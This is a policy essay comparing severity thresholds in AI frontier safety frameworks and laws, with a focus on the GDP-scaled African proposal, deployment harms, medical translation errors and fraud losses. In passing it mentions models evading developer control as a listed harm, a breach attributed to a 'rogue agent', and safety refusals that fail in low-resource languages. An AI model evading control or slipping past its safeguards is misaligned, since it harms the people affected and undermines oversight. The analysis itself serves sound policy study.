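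Wide agreement does not separate the other risks so neatly. The list includes the dangers of autonomous AI, which the Forum itself calls "entirely novel" and which can therefore hardly have the same long history of international agreement as nerve gas. It leaves out fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere. If wide agreement were the test, fraud would belong on the list more than automated AI research does. The companies would have to exclude it on other grounds, such as how quickly the harm happens or whether it can be remedied.

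People who agree that an outcome is terrible can also disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Two governments can be equally afraid of a pandemic, yet one might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it while the other insists on one in a million. Definitions of catastrophe differ widely too. The UK's national risk register, which the Forum cites, applies the term to events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the one in its Preparedness Framework.

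Both the Forum and Karnofsky want the public to have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Karnofsky's reason is that deciding which catastrophes justify costly safeguards involves value judgements.

Countries could reach different answers simply because some use AI more than others. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Karnofsky's comparison of costs and benefits, a country where few people use AI loses less from a delayed release today, but a pandemic would still reach it. It might therefore want stricter thresholds than the companies have set. The companies cannot know this without asking, because the country might instead want looser thresholds if it expected AI to make up for a shortage of doctors or teachers.

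### What poorer countries stand to lose

A supporter of the short list can argue that it protects poorer countries most. A country can stay out of the AI market and still suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack that AI made possible. OpenAI warns that a new biological agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions of people and that society would have few safeguards against it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Countries with few hospital beds, no vaccine industry and little ability to borrow would struggle most to cope.

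The death toll from COVID-19 partly supports this. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Lower-middle-income countries had 53% of these deaths but only a little over 40% of the world's people. India alone accounted for almost a third of the total, although its government disputed the estimate. High-income countries had 15%, close to their share of the population, but low-income countries had only 4%, well below theirs. Low-income countries have young populations, and COVID-19 mainly killed older people, which might not be true of a different pathogen. These countries also have some of the weakest death records.

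Access to vaccines followed income more closely. At the end of 2021, a year after mass vaccination began, about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in high-income countries had received two.

There is less evidence about cyberattacks. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti crippled computer systems at Costa Rica's finance ministry, disrupting tax collection and customs for weeks. Costa Rica, then a middle-income country, declared a national emergency, and the United States later pledged $25 million to help strengthen its defences. But in Ireland, one of the richest countries in the world, the health service needed about four months to recover from an attack by the same group in 2021. Two cases are too few to show whether poorer countries generally take longer to recover.

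The evidence from COVID-19 strongly supports keeping extreme risks on the list. It supports leaving other harms off only if adding them would weaken protection against the extreme ones, which depends on how limited the companies' attention is. Countries short of money and services also find it harder to cope with mass fraud or sudden unemployment, so the same vulnerability can be a reason for a longer list.

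Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, supports the companies' method without putting extreme risks first. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, he describes capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical ways to reduce "high-impact failures". He also ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness", and calls for fair access to computing power and data. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, the Philippines and other countries nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so these nominations are not evidence that those governments would choose the companies' list.

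## The case for scaling severe harm to the size of a country

A government can agree with OpenAI and Anthropic that frameworks should cover only severe harm and still object to how OpenAI measures severity. OpenAI sets its threshold for severe economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, whichever country suffers the loss. Only a handful of African countries produce that much in a year, so an AI-enabled disaster could ruin almost any economy on the continent without reaching the threshold.

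In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (February 2026) propose keeping the focus on severe risk but counting an economic loss as severe once it reaches 5% of one country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The death or grave injury of thousands of people would also count, as it does for OpenAI. They ask frontier developers to build a measure of this kind into their frameworks. Five of the nine authors belong to the ILINA Program, an African research group.

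### The severity bars side by side

Some of the thresholds that Ireri and colleagues discuss have since changed. They quote Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which used the same round numbers as OpenAI, but Anthropic's current policy gives no figure. They also describe New York's RAISE Act as covering harm to 100 or more people, which was the figure in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state replaced that text in March 2026. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers harm to more than 50 people, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An early draft of California's SB 53 also covered harm to more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly,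 but the enacted law covers harm to more than 50.

| Source of the bar | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | An AI model directly caused the harm, which would not have occurred without it |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | Gives existential threats and destabilised global systems as examples |
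| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The five selection criteria |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | A single incident |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident of a listed kind |
| New York, RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident of a listed kind |
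| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" level, 2025 | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Covers national emergencies of every kind |
| Ireri and colleagues, 2026 | Thousands dead or gravely injured over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of one country's annual GDP | Sudden harm that would not have occurred without frontier AI |

A billion dollars is 5% of a $20 billion economy. In any larger economy, including Kenya's, the American laws already set a lower financial threshold than Ireri and colleagues propose. Neither law's definition limits where the harm must happen, so a complying developer must consider a billion-dollar loss in Nairobi as well as one in Los Angeles.

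But the laws cover fewer causes of harm than the proposal, which has no list of causes. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), harm qualifies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. If a model gave the same wrong advice to a thousand clinics, the harm would not qualify under this text, however many patients died, but it could qualify under the proposal.

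### What 5% of GDP comes to

The paper's main example is a disaster that costs $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's range. This is about 150% of Kenya's annual output. Ireri and colleagues expect it would exhaust the country's $10 billion in foreign reserves, put the currency at risk and probably require a bailout lasting decades. The same loss is about 6% of the UK's annual output. The UK could spend its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the other $25 billion, and insurers would cover a significant part of the damage.

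The table applies the 5% rule to five countries. The GDP figures for São Tomé and Príncipe, Kenya and the UK come from the paper, and those for India and the United States are rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | About 240 times GDP |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% |
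| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 5.6% |
| India | $3.9 trillion | $195 billion | 5.1% |
| United States | $29 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.7% |

The comparison with reserves is rough, because governments hold them mainly to pay for imports and support the currency, not to cover every private loss. The main point still holds, because a country can lose more than it produces in a year. A government-led assessment put the damage and losses from Haiti's 2010 earthquake at about $7.8 billion, which was more than the country's entire output in 2009 but far below OpenAI's financial threshold. The earthquake would have passed OpenAI's threshold for deaths, but an attack on a country's banks might do as much financial damage and kill very few people.

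Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentage is debatable. They chose 5% because a country could probably recover from such a loss, while a much lower figure would include harms that nobody would call severe. They did not derive it from past disasters. For comparison, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that world output fell by about 15% in the first three years of the Great Depression, which is roughly 5% a year.

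A threshold of 5% of national output may be too high by the UK's standard. A loss of £30 billion would count as catastrophic on the UK's risk register but is only about 1% of British output. At 1%, Kenya's threshold would be $1.3 billion instead of $6.5 billion. However, the register is a planning tool, and a catastrophic rating does not oblige anyone to stop selling a product.

A bigger problem is that GDP measures the size of an economy, which is weak evidence of how poor its people are. The average Indian produces about a twentieth as much as the average Briton, but India has so many people that its threshold would be slightly higher than the UK's. The proposal would leave the financial threshold for more than 1.4 billion people about where OpenAI sets it now. The Indian state of Bihar has about twice as many people as Kenya and an economy not much smaller, but a $6.5 billion loss that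 would count as severe in Kenya would not count as severe in Bihar.

If a company replaced its fixed sum with the percentage, the threshold in the United States would rise to about $1.5 trillion. The company could avoid this by counting a loss as severe when it reaches either figure. Ireri and colleagues ask developers to "incorporate" thresholds that reflect context, which is compatible with keeping the fixed sum. Using either figure would not help Bihar, though. To do that, a company would have to compare losses with the incomes of the people affected, or calculate them by region, and both would be harder.

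### Small economies and ordinary crime

The proposed bar may be too low for the smallest economies. In 2016, long before frontier AI, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. This was a tiny fraction of Bangladesh's output, but a theft of that size from São Tomé and Príncipe would be about twice the bar. If developers applied the rule worldwide, the bar would be about $3 million in Tuvalu, whose economy produces roughly $60 million a year.

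A low figure can make sense. The UK register rates some cyberattacks that could kill up to 200 people and cost hundreds of millions of pounds as "moderate", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A loss of £500 million would be severe for São Tomé, where it would equal about four-fifths of annual output.

Thresholds scaled to each country would be hard for a company to apply, because developers release most models in many countries at once. If a severe loss in any one country were enough to stop a release, the smallest economy would set the threshold for all of them. Karnofsky's comparison of costs and benefits would almost never justify stopping a release at that threshold, because delaying a leading model costs far more than $41 million.

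The rule works better as a guide to what evaluators should test, and Ireri and colleagues give this use the most space. An evaluator who thinks a model could cost São Tomé more than $41 million would write a threat model and design a test. If the worry proved unfounded, the evaluator would have lost some time and computing power. A developer could also respond to a bad result in one country, for example by not selling a tool to hospitals there until it has fixed a fault. But local limits would do little against criminals, who can attack a country's banks from anywhere.

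#### The but-for condition

The proposal also excludes much ordinary crime, because it counts a harm as a severe AI risk only if the harm would not have occurred without frontier AI. Hackers robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 without frontier AI, so a similar theft would normally fail this test even if the thieves used a chatbot. Ireri and colleagues set this demanding standard to concentrate resources where the risk is greatest. The standard resembles OpenAI's net-new test and is stricter than California's law, which requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

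The wording could include a case where AI adds little damage and exclude one where it adds much more. Evaluators have to show that the harm could cross the threshold only because of frontier AI. Kenya's threshold is $6.5 billion. If a crime costs the country $5 billion a year and AI raises the total to $7 billion, the case qualifies because the total would have stayed below the threshold without AI. If the crime already costs $7 billion and AI raises the total to $20 billion, the case fails because the total was above the threshold before AI added $13 billion. Counting only the damage that AI adds, its marginal risk, would reverse both results and seems closer to the intended test.

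Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted a GDP-based bar in the documents it has published since February, and no one seems to have replied directly to the proposal.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Two countries can face the same danger and suffer very different harm. To explain why, Ireri and colleagues divide each risk into a hazard (the source of the danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage), and exposure (how much people and systems come into contact with it). If the hazard is a criminal using a model to break into computers, the vulnerability might be a hospital's outdated software, and exposure would depend on how many hospitals run it.

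*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already applied these terms to AI, with a chemical plant as an illustration. The owners can use less dangerous chemicals (reducing the hazard), build far from towns (reducing exposure) or give workers protective clothing (reducing vulnerability). A longer version of the formula adds the ability to recover:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

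The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula can't be used to calculate a result. The last term helps explain the case for a bar based on GDP, because a loss is easier to repair when it is small compared with the economy. The share of GDP lost is therefore a rough measure of how well a country could cope.

The paper's historical example is the World Health Organization's global campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, relied largely on sustained spraying, and used much the same approach everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. According to a later history of the campaign, which Ireri and colleagues quote, "nobody knew how to deal with the problems of tropical Africa" from the start. The hazard was the same, but in Africa far more people in affected areas lacked a strong public health system to treat existing cases while the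 money went into eradication. Some places would have done better to aim first for fewer infections. In 2021 malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in Africa, but was not among the top five on any other continent.

The example shows how badly a method can fail when its designers assume that conditions are the same everywhere. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the campaign applied a remedy, while a safety evaluation is meant to predict harm. Ireri and colleagues also accept that their method may miss entirely new dangers, because they start from known ones and consider how AI could magnify them.

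### Why test results may not carry over

A developer that tests only the model learns about the hazard but learns much less about vulnerability and exposure, which depend on where people use the model. Ireri and colleagues call this a portability gap, meaning that an evaluation designed for one setting may give false reassurance about another.

Medicine is their main example. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to make up for shortages of health workers. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. About 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa,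 so a model may also have less information about local patterns of disease.

A model might suggest the wrong treatment in one case out of a hundred. In a well-staffed hospital, a doctor might notice the mistake, or a laboratory result might contradict it. In a rural clinic, a single nurse may have to decide without a laboratory, and the connection may fail before the nurse can ask for a second opinion. The model makes the same mistakes in both places, but the clinic has fewer people to catch them. A developer that tested the model only in the hospital would underestimate the harm in the clinic.

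Failures can also spread from one system to another. A clinic depends on electricity, water and communications, and each of these may depend on the others. Rich countries have this problem too. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) raised its rating of a water supply failure to catastrophic after new analysis found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. Places with an unreliable power supply have less spare capacity to stop a failure from spreading.

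Some results should carry over well between countries. A model that can explain why a virus culture died can do so for a user anywhere. Its refusals may be less reliable, since a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language with little training data. Ireri and colleagues conclude that no form of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is unique to Africa. The mathematics of training is the same in every country, but unfamiliar conditions are more likely to expose faults that the model has everywhere. This gives developers a reason to test in African settings even if they care mainly about customers elsewhere.

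Ireri and colleagues make a good case that conditions differ, but they do not show how much this changes the results of safety tests. They report no experiment in which a model passed an evaluation in one setting and caused severe harm in another. Two of them also co-wrote *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), which makes the related and plausible forecast that advanced AI will have disproportionately severe impacts on the continent.

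The medical example would also need a very high death toll to meet the threshold. Clinical mistakes usually harm one patient at a time. To kill 2,000 people within a few months, a tool used in 1,000 clinics would have to cause two deaths per clinic on average. That could happen if every clinic relied on the same model during an epidemic and the model misread the symptoms. In ordinary times the deaths would probably be fewer and more spread out, and they would not count as severe harm under the proposal.

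Finding out would be cheap for a developer but expensive for many African researchers. They may have to pay $10 or more for every million tokens (fragments of text) that a leading model produces, and repeat the tests in several languages. The hardware to run the largest open models themselves would cost between $40,000 and $300,000, even second-hand. Ireri and colleagues want developers to provide free access and computing grants, and to work with African institutions that know local conditions.

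### Deaths and slow harms

The bar for deaths does not vary with a country's wealth or population. This is easy to defend, since a death is as great a loss in Kenya as in the UK, while losing the same sum of money does far more damage to a poor country. OpenAI's bar therefore already covers an event that kills thousands of people in a lower-income country. The GDP rule adds harms that impoverish a country without directly killing people on that scale.

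But if severity depends on whether a society can recover, population should matter too. In proportion to population, 500 deaths in São Tomé and Príncipe would equal about three million in India. Ireri and colleagues partly address this by counting hundreds of deaths as severe if they occur within weeks. They based the figures on recent violence in Africa, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in about a day in the Ethiopian town of Axum in 2020, and at least 3,000 deaths over five months after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. However, the definition they finally recommend to evaluators mentions only thousands, so it is unclear how much weight evaluators should give the lower figure.

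Under this scheme, a severe harm must be sudden, in the sense that it seems to break with what came before. The paper assumes that people can manage and recover from slow harms more easily, and it would classify a thousand deaths spread over a decade as a "societal impact" of AI. This is stricter than OpenAI's suddenness test, which also includes slow harms that nobody could remedy. The paper gives no time period for economic losses, so evaluators would have to decide whether losing 1% of GDP a year for five years counts.

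The assumption about recovery is weakest in the countries the proposal is meant to protect. A slow harm is easier to manage only if a government has the money and staff to respond, and the paper describes weak state capacity as common in Africa. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, applies the phrase "slow violence" to everyday failures, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes job losses among the continent's systemic risks. If automation gradually reduced a country's output by 5% over ten years, the country would end up as poor as after a sudden loss of the same size, but Ireri and colleagues would not classify the gradual loss as a severe AI risk.

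## The case for counting harms that arise in use

A third group of critics focuses on the slow harms that Ireri and colleagues set aside, and argues that capability thresholds measure the wrong thing. A threshold describes what a model can do, but people are often harmed because an organisation uses a fairly ordinary system in a place with weak courts, missing records or a language nobody tested it in.

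### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, made this argument in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks appear once somebody uses the system, and include discrimination, surveillance, language failures and people's inability to challenge an automated decision. A model can therefore pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm in another country, because the institutions there are different.

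Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but she criticizes people who write safety proposals for assuming a safe background. They expect courts to function, data protection authorities to have real powers, and electricity and internet connections to be reliable. They also expect workers to have formal jobs that leave records, and journalists and campaigners to expose failures.

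Suppose a disclosure rule requires a lender to publish how often its system wrongly rejects applicants, and the figure is 4%. If a regulator can fine the lender and rejected applicants can sue, the lender has a good reason to fix the system. If nobody can do either, publishing the figure changes nothing. Missing records cause a different problem. A market trader with no payslips may get a low credit score only because the system lacks data on their income, and a more capable model would lack the same data.

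Rich countries do not always have a safe background either. The UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that Alex Sobel, who chairs parliament's human rights committee, said no country's approach to regulating AI is fit for purpose. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual pay, then demanded money from many people who owed nothing. After a test case in 2019, the government conceded that the debt in question was unlawful, and it later promised A$721 million in refunds. Australia's courts did not prevent the harm, but they helped people get their money back, which is much harder where courts barely function. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so no capability threshold would have applied to it.

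### The human rights argument

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* against treating risk as an objective property of a model, because people decide which dangers to name, measure and act on, and do so for a purpose. They cite the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as examples of risk lists that serve a company's operational needs, such as setting priorities and complying with regulation. Such lists can also influence which risks the rest of society considers important.

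They worry most about responsibility. If the risk lies inside the model, managing it becomes a job for the developer and its technical experts. Fewer people then ask whose rights the company violated, who should answer for it and how victims can obtain a remedy.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is one of their examples. News reports described a rogue agent and out-of-control AI. The independent investigators identified several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the breach, but treated governance as outside their scope. The critique is broader than Orembo's because it applies to a risk that was already on OpenAI's list and to companies in rich countries.

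A human rights approach would also change how companies judge severity. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which governments endorsed in 2011, companies should consider how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Wrongly imprisoning one person could count as severe, whereas OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But the principles let a company deal with its most severe harms first, so they do not rule out a short list of risks.

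Governments have begun to apply human rights to AI more directly. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights on October 6, 2026, without a vote. The Council's resolutions do not bind companies.

Domino and Weedon are right that the frameworks reflect choices, but a list written by human rights lawyers would too. Domino and Weedon's argument does not establish which additional harms should be able to stop a release.

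### The African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025 by twenty-five researchers and practitioners, defines AI safety broadly, to include existential risks as well as ethical, economic and environmental ones. It takes its three risk categories (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, so its criticism concerns the mainstream list of risks less than who has contributed to it.

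Many of Segun and colleagues' examples concern governments. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the state would turn the cameras on its opponents. The researchers also found that only 26.8% of the states they measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute.

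They propose five measures:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

None of these would require a developer to change a threshold. The agenda is mainly a programme for African governments and institutions, and it emphasises sovereignty, meaning Africa's control over its own technology, more than the other two critiques do.

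Orembo wants some of the same things but is most concerned about evidence. Countries that cannot test imported systems have to rely on results from elsewhere. Few of Africa's 54 countries could staff an institute alone, so she proposes a regional one under the African Union. Domino and Weedon would not consider better testing enough. A developer could address much of Orembo's concern by testing its models in Swahili and Amharic, and still leave people they had harmed with nowhere to complain.

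### What the UN panel found

The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts from every region to the panel that wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel had about three months between its first meeting and publication. One member, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, also co-wrote the African agenda, so the two documents are not fully independent.

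The panel found that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI risks because of its reliance on foreign software, its limited capacity to cope with harm, and gaps in data that make systems perform worse locally. The evidence is uneven. Where the panel says the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse, it cites only a multilingual dataset of stereotypes, which cannot show how well a country would cope with an attack. Orembo credits the panel with a stronger warning, that AI is least predictable in low-resource environments, but the panel wrote about weaker performance and greater exposure.

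The panel warned that most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking settings. This helps explain why nobody has good figures for deployment harm in lower-income countries, so nobody can yet say how large the problem is.

The panel noted that developers still define their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. It concluded that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and environment, not just the model. It also reported that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

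The benefits of AI depend on local conditions too. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network could treat those found to have the disease. When the United Nations (2026) released the report on July 1, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

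#### Antibiotics and insecticides

One of the panel's examples concerns Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes". It also changed a sentence telling patients they had received intravenous antibiotics into one saying they had received insecticides.

These errors come from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They translated 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half of the sentences came from World Health Organization health information and half from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Native speakers rated the clinical risk of each translation, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

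In the discharge summaries, more than 17% of the mistranslations in each language posed a high clinical risk. One translation told a patient to put weight on a limb that should not have borne any. Another gave the dose and timing of amoxicillin but left out the drug's name. The researchers chose sentences to reveal a wide range of errors, so their results do not show how often the tool fails in everyday use. They also worked from existing texts and did not follow any patients.

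The tool was Google Translate, chosen because it is free and doctors already rely on it. It is not a frontier model, so safety frameworks would not normally apply to it. If a new chatbot made the same mistakes, they would probably not count as net new under OpenAI's test, because an existing tool already makes them. If the chatbot translated Tigrinya better than Google Translate does, delaying its release could leave patients with the worse tool for longer.

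The example also doesn't fit neatly under deployment risk. Poor performance in Tigrinya is a fault in the system itself, and a developer in California could find it by hiring people who speak the language. But where the system is used determines whether anyone notices the mistake in time. Nigatu and colleagues tried rewording the English and translating it into a related language first, but neither effectively reduced the danger when the underlying system was poor, so a clinic cannot solve the problem just by using the tool more carefully.

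### What a release threshold could do

Most deployment harms depend on both the model and the place. A rough formula shows how much the place matters in Ireri and colleagues' comparison of a hospital with a rural clinic:

chance of harm per use = chance of a dangerous error × chance that nobody catches it

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 2% of consultations. If the hospital's staff catch 95% of these errors, patients come to harm in 0.1% of consultations. If the clinic's nurse catches only 20%, patients come to harm in 1.6%. To make the clinic as safe as the hospital by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.125%. The clinic could achieve the same result by catching 95% of errors, for example with a pharmacist on call.

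A developer could refuse to release any model with a 2% error rate, but the hospital would then lose a tool it can use fairly safely. The clinic might also be worse off if the alternative is no medical advice. A single release threshold can't account for harms that vary this much between places, and it works better when the fault lies mostly in the model.

| Harm | Main cause | Who could prevent it | Would a release threshold help? |
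|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives dangerous help in a language where its refusals are weak | Safety training that concentrates on major languages | The developer | Yes |
| A translation tool names the wrong treatment | Poor performance in the language, and nobody to check it | The developer and the clinic | Partly; the developer could hold back that language |
| A lender rejects informal workers | Missing financial records | The lender and its regulator | Very little |
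| An agency stops welfare payments and allows no appeal | The agency's rules | Lawmakers and courts | No |
| Police track political opponents with facial recognition | Police powers and specialised software | The government and the exporting country | No |

The last row involves systems that frontier frameworks leave out. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, identify a similar gap in American export policy, which has relied on the computing power used to train a model. They argue that this focus on the largest models overlooks the specialised surveillance tools that companies export to African, Southeast Asian and Latin American states. Capability thresholds don't measure computing power, but a developer that applies them only to its strongest models will miss the same tools.

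#### Local rules and the institutions to enforce them

Local rules can target a particular use. A health ministry could refuse to buy a translation tool until the seller provides test results for Tigrinya. A legislature could require a human official to hear welfare appeals, or make companies liable when their systems injure patients. For most of the harms in the table, these measures would do more than any developer's threshold.

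Compensation rights and procurement checks rely on the same institutions that Orembo says are often missing. A right to compensation is of little use if a case takes ten years to reach court. A procurement officer who cannot test a foreign model has to rely on the seller's claims about it. Telling lower-income countries to regulate the problem themselves therefore again assumes that many of these institutions already work.

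Orembo proposes building the missing capacity, starting with the ability to produce evidence. A regional institute could test imported systems in local languages and institutions, and civil society groups could report harms that official records miss. Kenya has started by joining an international network of AI safety institutes and setting up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing new AI applications. Orembo does not ask developers to withhold a model because a country's courts are weak.

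This answer is convincing, but it makes the third view a better argument for testing and regulating AI where people use it than for adding release thresholds. Developers could still give regional institutes access to their models, say which languages they have tested, and block medical uses in languages where the model performs badly.

Developers have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The United Nations panel says the developer of such a model has almost no ability to prevent misuse after release. That makes the release decision more important, but a stricter threshold could also hurt the countries it is meant to protect. Developers in the Global South have already adapted open models for crop forecasts and medical imaging.

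### Where this view parts from the GDP-scaled proposal

Ireri and colleagues also want developers to test models in African settings, and one of them, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote the African agenda. They disagree with Orembo about which harms count. If an old computer system wrongly cut off 20,000 families' benefits over five years, Orembo would treat it as a safety failure, but Ireri and colleagues would exclude it because the harm was slow and did not need frontier AI.

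The narrower definition gives a developer a figure to test against, such as a $6.5 billion loss in Kenya. Orembo offers no equivalent, so a company would have to decide for itself when exclusion or discrimination had become serious enough to delay a model. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a translation tool needs to know how often the tool gets the medicine wrong and whether anyone in the clinic would notice, and has less need for such a figure.

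## Mass-scale fraud

Fraud is easier to compare with a severity bar than discrimination or exclusion, because its victims' financial losses can be added up. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites an estimate of $442 billion for worldwide losses in 2025. That would pass OpenAI's bar of hundreds of billions of dollars if AI were responsible for all of it. The case for a fraud threshold depends mainly on AI's share of the losses, which nobody has measured.

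### What fraud costs

| Area and year | Loss | What the figure counts | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | $442 billion | Survey answers, scaled up | 0.4% |
| East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | $88.3–114.1 billion | A UN estimate of scam losses | About 0.3% |
| Africa, 2025 | At least $5 billion | A security company's estimate for all cybercrime | About 0.2% |
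| United States, 2024 | $16.6 billion | Complaints to the FBI | 0.06% |
| United Kingdom, 2024–25 | $3.5 billion | Reports to the police | 0.1% |
| India, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Complaints to the authorities | 0.07% |
| Singapore, 2025 | $721 million | Reports to the police | 0.1% |

The global loss figure comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which asked 46,000 adults in 42 countries how much they had lost to scams and scaled up the answers. A survey can include victims who never went to the police. But very few people lose very large sums, so a handful of answers, accurate or mistaken, can change the total by billions.

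The Asian estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reported it in July. UNODC (2024) estimated losses in East and South-East Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023. Losses seem to have more than doubled in two years, although the newer estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand. Australians reported losing about A$2 billion to scams in 2024, so including them explains little of the rise. The rest could be real growth or a change in how UNODC counts.

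Africa's figures are the weakest. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* gives two totals that differ by a factor of ten. In the first, reported losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. These numbers closely match those from two INTERPOL operations, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. They probably count the victims found in each operation, which would make them weak evidence of how fast cybercrime is growing. A single investment scheme run from Zambia, with 60,000 victims and $300 million in losses, would account for more than 60% of the 2025 total.

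The second figure, at least $5 billion, comes from Serianu, a Kenyan security company, and includes ransomware and other attacks that are not fraud. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African countries, and 89% of the 36 that replied said underreporting was a problem.

National figures for Africa tend to cover one kind of fraud or one kind of institution. Criminals in Kenya used more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 to take over people's phone numbers and stole an estimated $3.8 million from their mobile wallets. Ghanaians lost $1.3 million to mobile money fraud in the first quarter of the year. Nigeria's banks and payment companies reported losing about 52 billion naira (roughly $35 million) in 2024. India's figure of $2.7 billion is much broader because the government runs a national portal and telephone line for complaints. The gap between India's and Nigeria's figures therefore reflects differences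 in how the countries count losses as well as in how much criminals steal.

### Who bears it

Rich countries lose the most in dollars. The United States reported $10 billion in losses in 2024 to scam operations based in South-East Asia, according to UN News (2026). Nigerian and South African gangs that impersonate company executives by email mostly target American and European firms.

The Zambian scheme's losses look larger relative to income. The scheme took an average of $5,000 from each victim, about four times Zambia's annual output per person. The average complaint to the FBI in 2024 involved a loss of about $19,000, less than three months of American output per person. The comparison is rough because INTERPOL does not say where the scheme's victims lived, and cryptocurrency investors are probably better off than their neighbours. Output per person also overstates what most households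 have to spend.

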